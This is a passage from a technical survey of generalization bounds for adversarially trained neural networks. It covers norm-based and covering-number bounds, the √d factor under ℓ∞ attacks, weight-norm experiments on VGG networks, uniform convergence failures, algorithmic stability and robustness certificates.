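The difficulty arose because the earlier proof, by Farnia and colleagues, compared the network's outputs at two attacked inputs, one chosen against the original weights and the other against the noisy weights. When two perturbations are almost equally bad, a tiny change in the weights can make the attacker switch from one to the other. The attacked input then jumps, and the scores can too, even though the worst-case margin hardly changes.

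Xiao, Sun and Luo therefore compare the worst-case margins directly. If the noise changes the ordinary margin at each input x by at most c‖x‖₂, the argument behind the lemma shows that it changes the worst-case margin by at most c(‖x‖₂ + ε) under a Euclidean attack. The proof of Neyshabur and colleagues then works almost unchanged. The main term of the new bound is

(B + ε) · L√h · s₁s₂⋯s_L · √(Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_F²/sᵢ²) / (γ√n),

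without constants and logarithms. At ε = 0 it equals the earlier bound, and for an ℓ∞ attack B + ε becomes √d(B_∞ + ε). In the toy network, using the attacked length of 12.8, the term rises from 12.5 to 16.

The new bound removes the additional factor, at least 8.3 in the FGM example, that appears in the bound of Farnia and colleagues. It covers the true worst-case perturbation instead of the one that a particular algorithm finds. It extends to any attack that keeps the inputs below a known length, and to residual networks, where sᵢ + 1 replaces each spectral norm sᵢ. The training method *S2O* (2026) builds on this bound because the bound doesn't have the additional factor.

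Xiao, Sun and Luo conclude that the extra terms in earlier bounds were purely mathematical and don't explain why robust generalization is poor. The new proof supports this for the gradient term, since it gives a valid bound without that term. They suggest that larger weights after adversarial training are a more likely explanation, but an upper bound of this kind can't identify a cause. They also point out that norm-based bounds are far too large in practice, with or without an attack.

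### The 2017 bound under attack

The PAC-Bayesian bound still contains √h. *Bridging the Gap*, by Xiao, Sun, Long and Su, replaces this factor with logarithms and arrives at the form of the 2017 bound. Let aᵢ be a limit on the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the i-th weight matrix, and let B̃ again be the largest Euclidean length of an attacked training input. For a κ-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust generalization gap is at most

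Õ( κB̃ · s₁s₂⋯s_L · ( Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / √n + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

The attacker may choose from any set of perturbations, and affects the bound only through B̃.

The proof uses a "uniform" covering number, designed to work with adversarial examples while staying about as small as the covering numbers for ordinary learning. The following derivation gives a bound of the same form and shows why the entrywise norm appears, though it isn't taken from the paper.

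We can use Maurey's sparsification lemma to approximate a weight matrix without reference to any inputs. The building blocks are matrices with a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, and there are at most 2h² of them. A matrix whose absolute entries add up to a is a weighted sum of these blocks with total weight a. Some combination of k blocks therefore lies within a/√k of the matrix in Frobenius norm. For an error of t, this gives

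ln(covering number) ≤ ⌈a²/t²⌉ · ln(2h²).

The spectral norm of the error is also at most t, so for any input, the approximate layer's output is off by at most t times the input's length. If a combination exceeds the spectral limit, we can replace it with a nearby matrix that satisfies all the limits, which at most doubles the error. The errors accumulate across layers as in the 2017 proof, with B̃ in place of the length of the training inputs. Dividing the total error among the layers gives the same exponents, 2/3 and 3/2. By the lemma, this cover also works for the worst-case losses, and Dudley's integral completes the proof.

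The published 2017 bound uses the (2,1) norm, which is never larger than the sum of the absolute entries. Its cover has to be accurate only on the n training inputs, whereas the adversarial bound's cover has to be accurate at every input the attacker could choose. This stricter requirement calls for a larger cover. For a single neuron with d = 3,072 inputs and a weight vector of Euclidean length at most W, a cover that is accurate to within t in every direction needs at least (W/t)^d elements to fill the volume of the ball of possible weight vectors. If the ℓ1 norm is at most W, Maurey's lemma gives a cover whose size has a logarithm of about (W/t)² ln(2d).

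| W/t | Log of cover size, Euclidean limit (at least) | Log of cover size, ℓ1 limit (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 | 35 |
| 10 | 7,100 | 870 |
| 100 | 14,000 | 87,000 |

The ℓ1 limit is a great help at coarse scales. At fine scales, Maurey's cover grows larger than one based on counting weights.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* shows that a parameter count determines how fast covering numbers grow at very fine scales. For a fixed architecture with bounded weights and biases, the smallest cover accurate to within t at every input grows like (1/t)^(S−H) as t shrinks, where S is the number of parameters and H is the number of hidden neurons. We subtract H because we can rescale each hidden ReLU neuron without changing the function. For the toy network with biases, this removes only 2,000 of about 1.8 million parameters. The 2024 bound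 can still avoid the parameter count because Dudley's integral doesn't have to include the finest scales.

### Why the 2019 lower bound still holds

*Bridging the Gap* reports that the dependence on width and dimension becomes only logarithmic, and concludes that robust and standard generalization have nearly identical complexity. This may seem to contradict Yin and colleagues, whose lower bound for the margins under an ℓ∞ attack grows like √d.

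The two results are compatible because B̃ can be as large as B + ε√d, the same length as in the lower bound. The 2024 upper bound is logarithmic only in its explicit dependence on d. If B stays fixed while d grows, the upper bound eventually grows at least like √d as well.

The entrywise norms in the upper bound can also depend on d. The lower bound comes from linear functions with similar weights on all d coordinates, and the ℓ1 norm of such a weight vector is about √d times its Euclidean norm. A class with fixed limits aᵢ therefore excludes these functions once d is large enough, and raising the limits to include them can add another factor of √d to the upper bound.

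In the toy network, the (2,1) norms of the layers are 20, 20 and 2. The entrywise norms are the same if every neuron has only one nonzero weight, but they are up to about 30 times as large if each neuron's weights are all equal in magnitude.

| Toy network | Correction factor | Main term without attack | Main term with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron uses one input | 33 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Each neuron uses all its inputs equally | 988 | 35 | 45 |

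These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The attack raises the main term by 28% in both rows. For dense weights, the change of norm raises it by a factor of 30, but this increase comes from the proof technique, not the attack. The 2024 theorem is therefore closer to the original version of the 2017 bound, which also used the sum of absolute entries, than to the published version.

Matching upper bounds also don't imply matching generalization gaps. If an attacker can replace each training image with any input of length at most B, then B̃ = B and the bound is the same as without an attack, because the theorem accounts for the attacker only through the length of the inputs. But the worst-case loss under this attack depends only on the label, so the robust gap is close to zero once there are many examples of each class.

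### How large the term is

The √d that remains in B̃ comes from measuring the ℓ∞ attack in the Euclidean norm, so its effect depends on the inputs' Euclidean norm.

If the pixel values of an image have a root mean square of v, the image has length v√d. The perturbation has length ε√d, so their ratio is ε/v at every resolution. For ε = 8/255 and v = 0.5, this is about 6%. The ratio grows like √d only if we hold the length of the image fixed, which makes the pixel values smaller as the resolution rises.

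| Inputs | d | Length of input | Length of perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 colour image, v = 0.5 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 1.74 | 6% |
| 224 × 224 colour image, v = 0.5 | 150,528 | 194 | 12.2 | 6% |
| 224 × 224 colour image, rescaled to length 27.7 | 150,528 | 27.7 | 12.2 | 44% |
| Toy network, ε = 0.1 | 784 | 10 | 2.8 | 28% |

In the third row, typical pixel values are only about 0.07, so an attack of 8/255 is large even relative to a single pixel's value. Subtracting the average colour, as many training programs do, also makes the inputs shorter. If the remaining values have a root mean square of 0.25, the ratio is about 13%, again at any resolution.

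The 2023 and 2024 bounds are proportional to the length of the attacked inputs divided by √n. We would need about 13% more training examples to offset a 6% increase, and about 64% more to offset the 28% increase in the toy network. These numbers are modest compared with the difference between standard and robust generalization in practice.

Converting between ℓ∞ and Euclidean attack sizes can matter more when a result depends on whether the perturbation exceeds a fixed length. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends its Euclidean analysis to ℓ∞ attacks by multiplying the attack size by at most √d, and states that the proofs don't otherwise change. But the Euclidean analysis predicts a large robust test error once the attack size reaches the length of a certain vector in the data model. Even a small ℓ∞ attack, when multiplied by √d, can exceed the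 range in which the positive guarantee applies. This doesn't show that the ℓ∞ attack succeeds, since the Euclidean ball contains many perturbations that the ℓ∞ attacker can't use.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) studies worst cases over whole data distributions. Its theory also has no separate dimension penalty, because it includes the dimension in the size of the allowed change to the distribution. In its tests, convolutional networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images had a larger generalization gap at d = 196 than at d = 3,136, whereas Yin and colleagues found that the gap grew with dimension for linear classifiers. Such comparisons are hard to interpret without knowing how the attack changes relative to the pixel values.

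### Why ℓ1 limits on the weights remove the factor

We can avoid the conversion by measuring the inputs in the ℓ∞ norm from the start. The matching norm for the weights is then its dual, the ℓ1 norm. For a neuron with weights w, the weighted sum of the inputs is at most ‖w‖₁B_∞ in absolute value, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change this sum by as much as ε‖w‖₁.

The same step works at every later layer. If no output of a layer changes by more than some amount, the input to a neuron in the next layer changes by at most that amount times the ℓ1 norm of the neuron's weights. We never convert to Euclidean length, so no factor of √d appears. This is why the ℓ1 theorem of Xiao and colleagues contains B_∞ + ε, which doesn't grow with d.

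Whether the bound improves depends on the weights. Take a neuron with a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, a small colour image whose pixel values can be as large as 1, and an attack of size ε = 8/255. Both ways of measuring give an upper limit on the neuron's input under attack:

| Neuron | Limit from Euclidean norms, ‖w‖₂ · √d(1 + ε) | Limit from ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, ‖w‖₁ · (1 + ε) |
|---|---|---|
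| Equal weights on all 3,072 inputs | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| A single non-zero weight | 57.2 | 1.03 |

The factor √d disappears for the sparse neuron, but for the dense neuron it moves from the inputs into ‖w‖₁ and the limit stays the same. In a deep network, dense weights can add a factor of up to the square root of the width at every layer. This matters in practice because the product of the ℓ1 norms was larger than the product of the Frobenius norms in networks that Xiao and colleagues trained.

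The ℓ1 theorem also has a factor of √N that the 2018 version for ordinary learning doesn't have. Khim and Loh avoided √N under attack, but only for their tree transform. None of the upper bounds in this section combines ℓ1 limits, the true worst-case loss and a purely logarithmic dependence on d without using Euclidean input lengths.

### Extensions to other models

Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, does a similar calculation for more specialized networks, which reconstruct a signal from incomplete, noisy measurements. Each layer performs one step of an optimization algorithm, and all layers share a learned matrix. Kouni bounds how much the attacked network's output changes when this matrix changes, and then covers the set of possible matrices. The resulting bound on the generalization gap grows roughly like √(L · ln(1 + ε)), where L is the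 depth and ε is the attack size, and like the square root of the number of rows in the matrix.

The attack appears inside a logarithm in this bound, as in the ramp-loss calculation above. However, Kouni analyses only the perturbation from a Euclidean version of FGSM, and assumes that the norm of the loss gradient stays above a positive constant. The bound therefore doesn't cover the worst perturbation or the conversion from ℓ∞ to Euclidean length.

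Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers*, found that the effect of dimension depends on how a quantum classifier encodes its inputs. The classifier turns each input into a quantum state and computes a score linear in that state. Its adversarial complexity is at most its ordinary complexity plus an attack term.

- Amplitude encoding stores the input in the coefficients of the state. The attack term in the bound then grows at least linearly with d.
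- Angle encoding uses each coordinate to rotate a separate quantum bit. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the attack term is proportional to (2ε)^d, so it vanishes rapidly with dimension if ε is below ½.
- If the attacker changes the quantum state directly, the encoding matters only through the dimension of the state space.

For direct attacks on the state, the attack term contains the same kind of norm-matching factor that Awasthi and colleagues found for linear classifiers. The factor is max(1, m^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)), where m is the dimension of the state space, the attack is limited in ℓr norm, and the classifier is limited in ℓp norm. Choosing matching norms removes it, just as an ℓ1 limit on the classifier removes √d under an ℓ∞ attack. But the bound of Georgiou and colleagues contains another factor of m, which no choice of norm removes.

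## 2019 to 2026: the bounds tested against trained networks

### How large the robust gap is

Early adversarial training reached only 47% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test images, but that accuracy has since risen considerably. Researchers now usually measure it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at ε = 8/255.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected results for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%, and the best reaches 75.28%. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) made that model by changing the activations of a trained network with 73.71% accuracy to suppress small variations in the features. The previous best, about 74%, came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

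The leaderboard behind these figures, RobustBench, records test accuracy but not training accuracy. Since training accuracy can't exceed 100%, we can still work out the largest gap each model could have:

| CIFAR-10 model | Robust test accuracy | Largest possible gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early adversarial training | 47% | 53 |
| A 2019 model on RobustBench | 59.53% | 40.5 |
| Best model before Amini and colleagues | 73.71% | 26.3 |
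| Amini and colleagues | 75.28% | 24.7 |

The first figure comes from PGD, which tends to give slightly higher accuracy than AutoAttack.

More data explains much of this progress. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic ones. They also trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images, and found that larger networks, more images and more realistic images all helped. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also credits the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images.

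Most of these runs had enough data for the network to train on each image only once. Its loss on an image before training on it is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new images of the same kind, so the network can overfit very little. The remaining errors must come mostly from failing to fit attacked images, or from differences between synthetic and real images.

Early stopping, which lowered robust test error in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. The gap shrinks by more than test accuracy improves, because training accuracy falls too. The practice is still common. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example, checks accuracy on held-out images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. It reaches 50.45% accuracy with a small network and a form of adversarial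 training that takes little compute.

Some of the remaining test error may have nothing to do with generalization. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computation we use. In a small study, people also got about 90% of the attacked images right, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that its original label no longer fit.

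### Weight norms in 88 trained networks

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the quantities in their bounds help explain these gaps. They trained 88 VGG networks, which are convolutional networks with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without adversarial training. The attack was PGD with ε = 8/255, using 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. For each network, they divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the margin, which they took as the 5th percentile over the training set. For adversarially trained networks, they measured the margins on attacked images.

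The results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Standard | attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The zero in the second row results from complete failure on both sets of images. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 classified only 19% and 21% of attacked test images correctly.

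Adversarial training consistently produced larger norm products and smaller margins. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain the gaps by writing each bound as C·W, where W is the norm product divided by the margin and C contains all other factors, and then treating the gap as proportional to the bound.

- On clean images, the gap rises from 10.45 to 26.34 points because adversarial training increases W.
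- For the adversarially trained network, the gap rises from 26.34 to 58.90 points under attack because the adversarial bound has a larger C.

The second step doesn't work. Xiao and colleagues use the 2018 bound of Golowich and colleagues for the gap without an attack and their own bound for the gap under attack. The latter has an additional factor of about h√(ln L) because its proof counts weights. This factor remains when ε = 0, even though the two gaps are then the same. With h at least 3,072 and 19 layers, the factor exceeds 5,000, whereas the measured gaps differ by a factor of 2.2.

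We could instead keep only the part of C that comes from the attack, which is the increase in the length of the inputs. For ordinary images this increase is about 6% to 13%, depending on how we centre the colour values. An increase of that size would raise a gap of 26.34 points to between 28 and 30, far short of 58.90.

Margins could account for more of the difference. The explanation uses the same W for both gaps, but the margins in W are measured on attacked images. The same network has larger margins on clean images, so W should be smaller for the clean gap.

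The first step is more plausible because it compares two networks using the same bound. But the gap is not proportional to W in general, since the norm products grow by several orders of magnitude from VGG-11 to VGG-19 while the gaps stay in roughly the same range. The bounds also exceed 10⁹, although no gap can exceed 1. The experiments show that larger norms accompany adversarial training in VGG networks, but not that they cause the larger gap.

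### Changing the norms with weight decay

Weight decay gives a more direct test because it changes the norms while the task stays the same. When Xiao and colleagues added it to adversarial training, both the norm product and the robust gap fell. With stronger weight decay on VGG-16, from 0.001 to 0.009, the gap narrowed further and was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007.

However, the training error also rose. From 0.006 upwards, the 5th-percentile margin on the training set was negative, so the network misclassified more than 5% of the attacked training images. At 0.009, both training and test error were 90%, which is chance level for ten classes. Part of the narrowing therefore reflects a worse fit to the training data. At the best setting, the norm measure for the adversarially trained network was 6.01 × 10¹², still about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training.

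Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms can't fit attacked images, so adversarial training has to find networks with large norms. They describe this as a hypothesis that needs larger experiments.

Large weight norms also don't necessarily make a trained network more sensitive to its inputs. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training lowers the average ℓ1 norm of the network's gradient with respect to its input. To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes a score by ε times this norm. They also prove, for networks with one hidden layer, that an objective closely related to adversarial training favours classifiers with small ℓ1 gradients as the width and the amount of data grow and the attack shrinks.

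The norm product is only an upper bound on sensitivity, and these results suggest that it can rise while sensitivity near the data falls.

### Do norm measures predict generalization?

Xiao and colleagues varied only a few aspects of training. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran a much broader test on ordinary networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. They stopped each run at the same training loss and computed about 40 complexity measures.

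To score a measure, they compared networks in pairs. A good measure should be larger for the network with the larger generalization gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs for which this holds minus the share for which the order is reversed, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

A high τ can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues found that a measure that detects a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random would reach a τ of 0.362, because depth affects the gap in their experiments. They therefore also compared networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The same measure scores 0.11 under this stricter method.

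Many norm-based measures predicted the generalization gap poorly, and some correlated with it in the wrong direction. The product of spectral norms had a very strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks with larger products tended to generalize better. Sharpness measures, which describe how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, did best overall.

The 2017 AlexNet experiments, in which spectral norms and margins tracked the difficulty of the task, seem to conflict with this because they compared true labels with random ones. Jiang and colleagues warn that changing the data in this way can be misleading. Norms may grow when a task is harder to fit and still fail to predict which of two networks generalizes better on the same task. The VGG experiments also mostly compare tasks of different difficulty, because attacked images are harder to fit than clean ones.

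A measure can also do well on average but fail completely in some conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) therefore evaluated 24 measures by their worst case over many experimental conditions, using 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure had at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Some measures did well in about 90% of conditions on SVHN alone, but none was reliable across both datasets.

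*Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile these measures are, points out that modest changes to the optimizer or the stopping rule usually have little effect on a network's test performance but change many of the measures a lot. Norm-based bounds can also move in the wrong direction as the training set grows. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter had already reported experiments in which the norms grew so quickly with the number of examples that the bounds increased while the test error fell.

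*Fantastic Robustness Measures*, by Kim, Park and colleagues, is a large study of adversarially trained networks. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites this study and earlier work as evidence that increasing the margin beyond some point can worsen robust generalization. A margin bound suggests that larger margins improve generalization, but only if the norms stay fixed, and in practice margins and norms change together.

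### When uniform convergence fails for the networks that training finds

Nagarajan and Kolter showed that a uniform guarantee can fail even when it is restricted to the networks that training produces. In some of their examples, as Nagarajan writes in his thesis, any uniform convergence bound is vacuous.

A simplified version of their linear example shows why. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to y/√1,000, and 1.6 million coordinates of Gaussian noise. The noise vector has length about 2. We train on n = 1,000 examples by setting the weight vector to the sum of all yᵢxᵢ.

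On a new example, the signal contributes 1 to the margin. The noise contributes only about ±0.1, because noise vectors from different examples are nearly orthogonal. The classifier is therefore almost always right.

The margin on a training example is about 5. The weight vector contains that example's own noise, so the squared length of the noise, about 4, is added to the margin.

If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the margin on each example becomes about 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. But the reversed set is just as likely a sample as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

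A uniform guarantee has to hold for every classifier in the class on most samples. Even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm learns from typical samples, the guarantee has to cover the learned classifier on the reversed set. The classifier's error on that set is 100% and its expected error is nearly 0, so the guarantee can't bound the gap between them by much less than 1.

One of several replies is that the failure concerns two-sided guarantees. In the example, the sample error is much higher than the expected error, whereas a bound on test error only has to rule out an expected error much higher than the sample error. A one-sided guarantee does hold for this class, but only because we already know that all its classifiers have a low expected error.

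Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, found a more useful restriction for a linear regression problem. They require a guarantee only for small-norm predictors that fit the given sample perfectly. This kind of restriction removes the difficulty in our example, because the classifier doesn't fit the reversed set.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) instead compares the trained classifier with a simpler substitute. Here we could make the substitute by deleting all the noise weights. This leaves the same classifier whichever sample we trained on, so uniform convergence is easy to prove for it. The trained classifier and its substitute rarely disagree on new examples, so the trained classifier also has a low error. We can therefore still use uniform convergence in the proof, as long as we don't apply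 it directly to the trained classifier.

### The same example under attack

A calculation that isn't in these papers shows that an attack changes the conclusion. The weight vector has an ℓ1 norm of about 64,000 because it has small weights on 1.6 million noise coordinates. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε = 0.00005, about 3% of a typical noise coordinate, lowers every margin by about 3.2.

| Examples | Margin without attack | Margin under attack |
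|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 | 1.8 |
| New | 1 | −2.2 |

The robust error is now 0% on the training set and nearly 100% on new examples, so the robust gap is close to 1. A bound of 1 is therefore accurate here.

The margins on training data and new data differ by 4 with or without the attack. Without it, both margins are positive, so the error rates are the same and don't reveal the difference. The attack lowers both margins by the same amount, which pushes one of them below zero and makes the error rates differ.

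Memorizing the training images could also explain VGG-19's two gaps on clean and attacked images. It could raise the margins on training images above those on test images, and an attack would then turn this difference in margins into a difference in errors, even if it didn't make the function class much more complex. Comparing the full distributions of training and test margins, with and without an attack, would test this explanation.

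### Robust learning outside the class

An algorithm may still learn a robust classifier when uniform convergence fails for the robust loss. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable if the algorithm may return a classifier from outside the class. They also prove that no algorithm can robustly learn some of these classes if it has to return a classifier from the class.

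A simplified version of their construction shows how this can happen. Take 3m inputs, all labeled +1. The class has a function for every choice of m of these inputs. Each function outputs +1 almost everywhere, but has a flaw near each of its m chosen inputs and none near the others. A flaw is a point where the function outputs −1 and that an attacker can reach from the input. No two functions share a flaw.

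The class has VC dimension 1, because a single −1 identifies the function. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over 2m of the inputs, chosen so that one function has no flaws there. After seeing m examples, the learner can choose a function with no flaws near them, but the examples don't determine which other inputs can occur. For a random choice of the 2m inputs, any function the learner returns has an expected robust error of at least 1/4. Since m can be as large as we like, no fixed number of examples is enough for every such problem.

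The function that always outputs +1 solves all of these problems, but it isn't in the class. The general method of Montasser and colleagues takes a majority vote of several functions from the class. The number of examples in their guarantee can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

Adversarial training searches within a fixed architecture, so it is a "proper" method in this sense. The result doesn't show that adversarial training fails for ordinary neural networks, since the class above is artificial. Xiao and colleagues also point out that this approach doesn't provide a way to compute a bound for neural networks.

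### Guarantees based on the training algorithm

Algorithmic stability bounds the generalization gap without considering the worst function in a class. An algorithm is β-stable if replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most β. The expected generalization gap is then at most β. To prove this, we replace one training example with a new one and retrain. Both examples come from the same distribution, so the original model's expected loss on the old example equals the retrained model's expected loss on the new one. By stability, the two models' losses on the new example differ by at most β, so the original model's expected losses on the old and new examples also differ by at most β.

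Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, showed that stochastic gradient descent is stable when the loss is convex and smooth in the weights and changes by at most the distance the weights move. If we run the algorithm on two datasets of n examples that differ in one, steps on shared examples don't move the two sets of weights further apart. A step on the differing example adds at most twice the step size α to the distance between them, and this happens once in n steps on average. After T steps, the expected difference in loss is therefore at most 2αT/n. With α = 0.01, T = 10,000 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.004.

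Under attack, the worst-case loss isn't smooth, because its gradient jumps when the attacker switches to a different perturbation. Even a step on a shared example can then push the two runs apart. If each jump is at most 0.1, these steps can add as much as αT × 0.1 = 10 to the bound, and this term doesn't shrink as n grows. Xiao and colleagues report that several stability studies give this lack of smoothness as a possible reason for poor robust generalization. The bound also grows with T, which is consistent with the success of early stopping. The calculation doesn't apply directly to deep networks, because their losses aren't convex.

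Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, measure the complexity of the set of updates an optimizer could make from its current state, instead of the complexity of the class of networks. Their version of Rademacher complexity measures how strongly the random errors in a batch's gradient can line up with one of these updates. If this complexity is small and the loss is smooth enough, the next update is likely to reduce the expected loss on new data. The analysis compares optimizers one step at a time and assumes fresh examples in each batch. It doesn't bound the final network's generalization gap or cover adversarial attacks.

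Non-vacuous bounds exist for some ordinary networks. Rana and colleagues cite Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 optimized a PAC-Bayesian bound for networks with random weights. Neither the stability bounds nor the complexity of updates gives a non-vacuous value for an adversarially trained deep network.

### Certificates for single inputs

A certificate of robustness, unlike a generalization bound, applies only to one particular input. It proves that no allowed perturbation of that input changes the network's prediction. The proof uses the trained network and needs no assumption about where the input came from.

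Lipschitz constants give a simple robustness certificate, one of the approaches that Luo and colleagues survey. The toy network from earlier sections has a single output and a Lipschitz constant of at most 8. If an input has a margin of 10, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below 10/8 = 1.25 can change the prediction. The product of spectral norms that makes the 2017 generalization bound so large can thus still give a useful result for a single input. This certificate doesn't cover every ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 and d = 784, because those perturbations can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

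*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of held-out images for which a verifier proves robustness. This share can't exceed the accuracy under AutoAttack, because a proof rules out every harmful perturbation, including those an attack may miss.

If we certify images that played no part in training or in choosing the network, we also get a guarantee for new images. The network is fixed before we look at this sample, so the argument for a single function applies and we don't need uniform convergence. With 10,000 images, the certified accuracy on the sample exceeds the true certified accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points with probability at most 5%.

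The semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues guaranteed that a network's robust error on the MNIST test set was at most 35% at ε = 0.1. If the test images had no influence on the network, its robust error on new images is at most about 36%, with 95% confidence. This is a non-vacuous guarantee for a robust network, but it comes from held-out data and doesn't explain why the network generalized from its training images.

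On CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 43.3% for its largest network and 49.0% for an older method, both for Euclidean perturbations of length up to 108/255, or about 0.42. An ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 can produce perturbations about four times as long.
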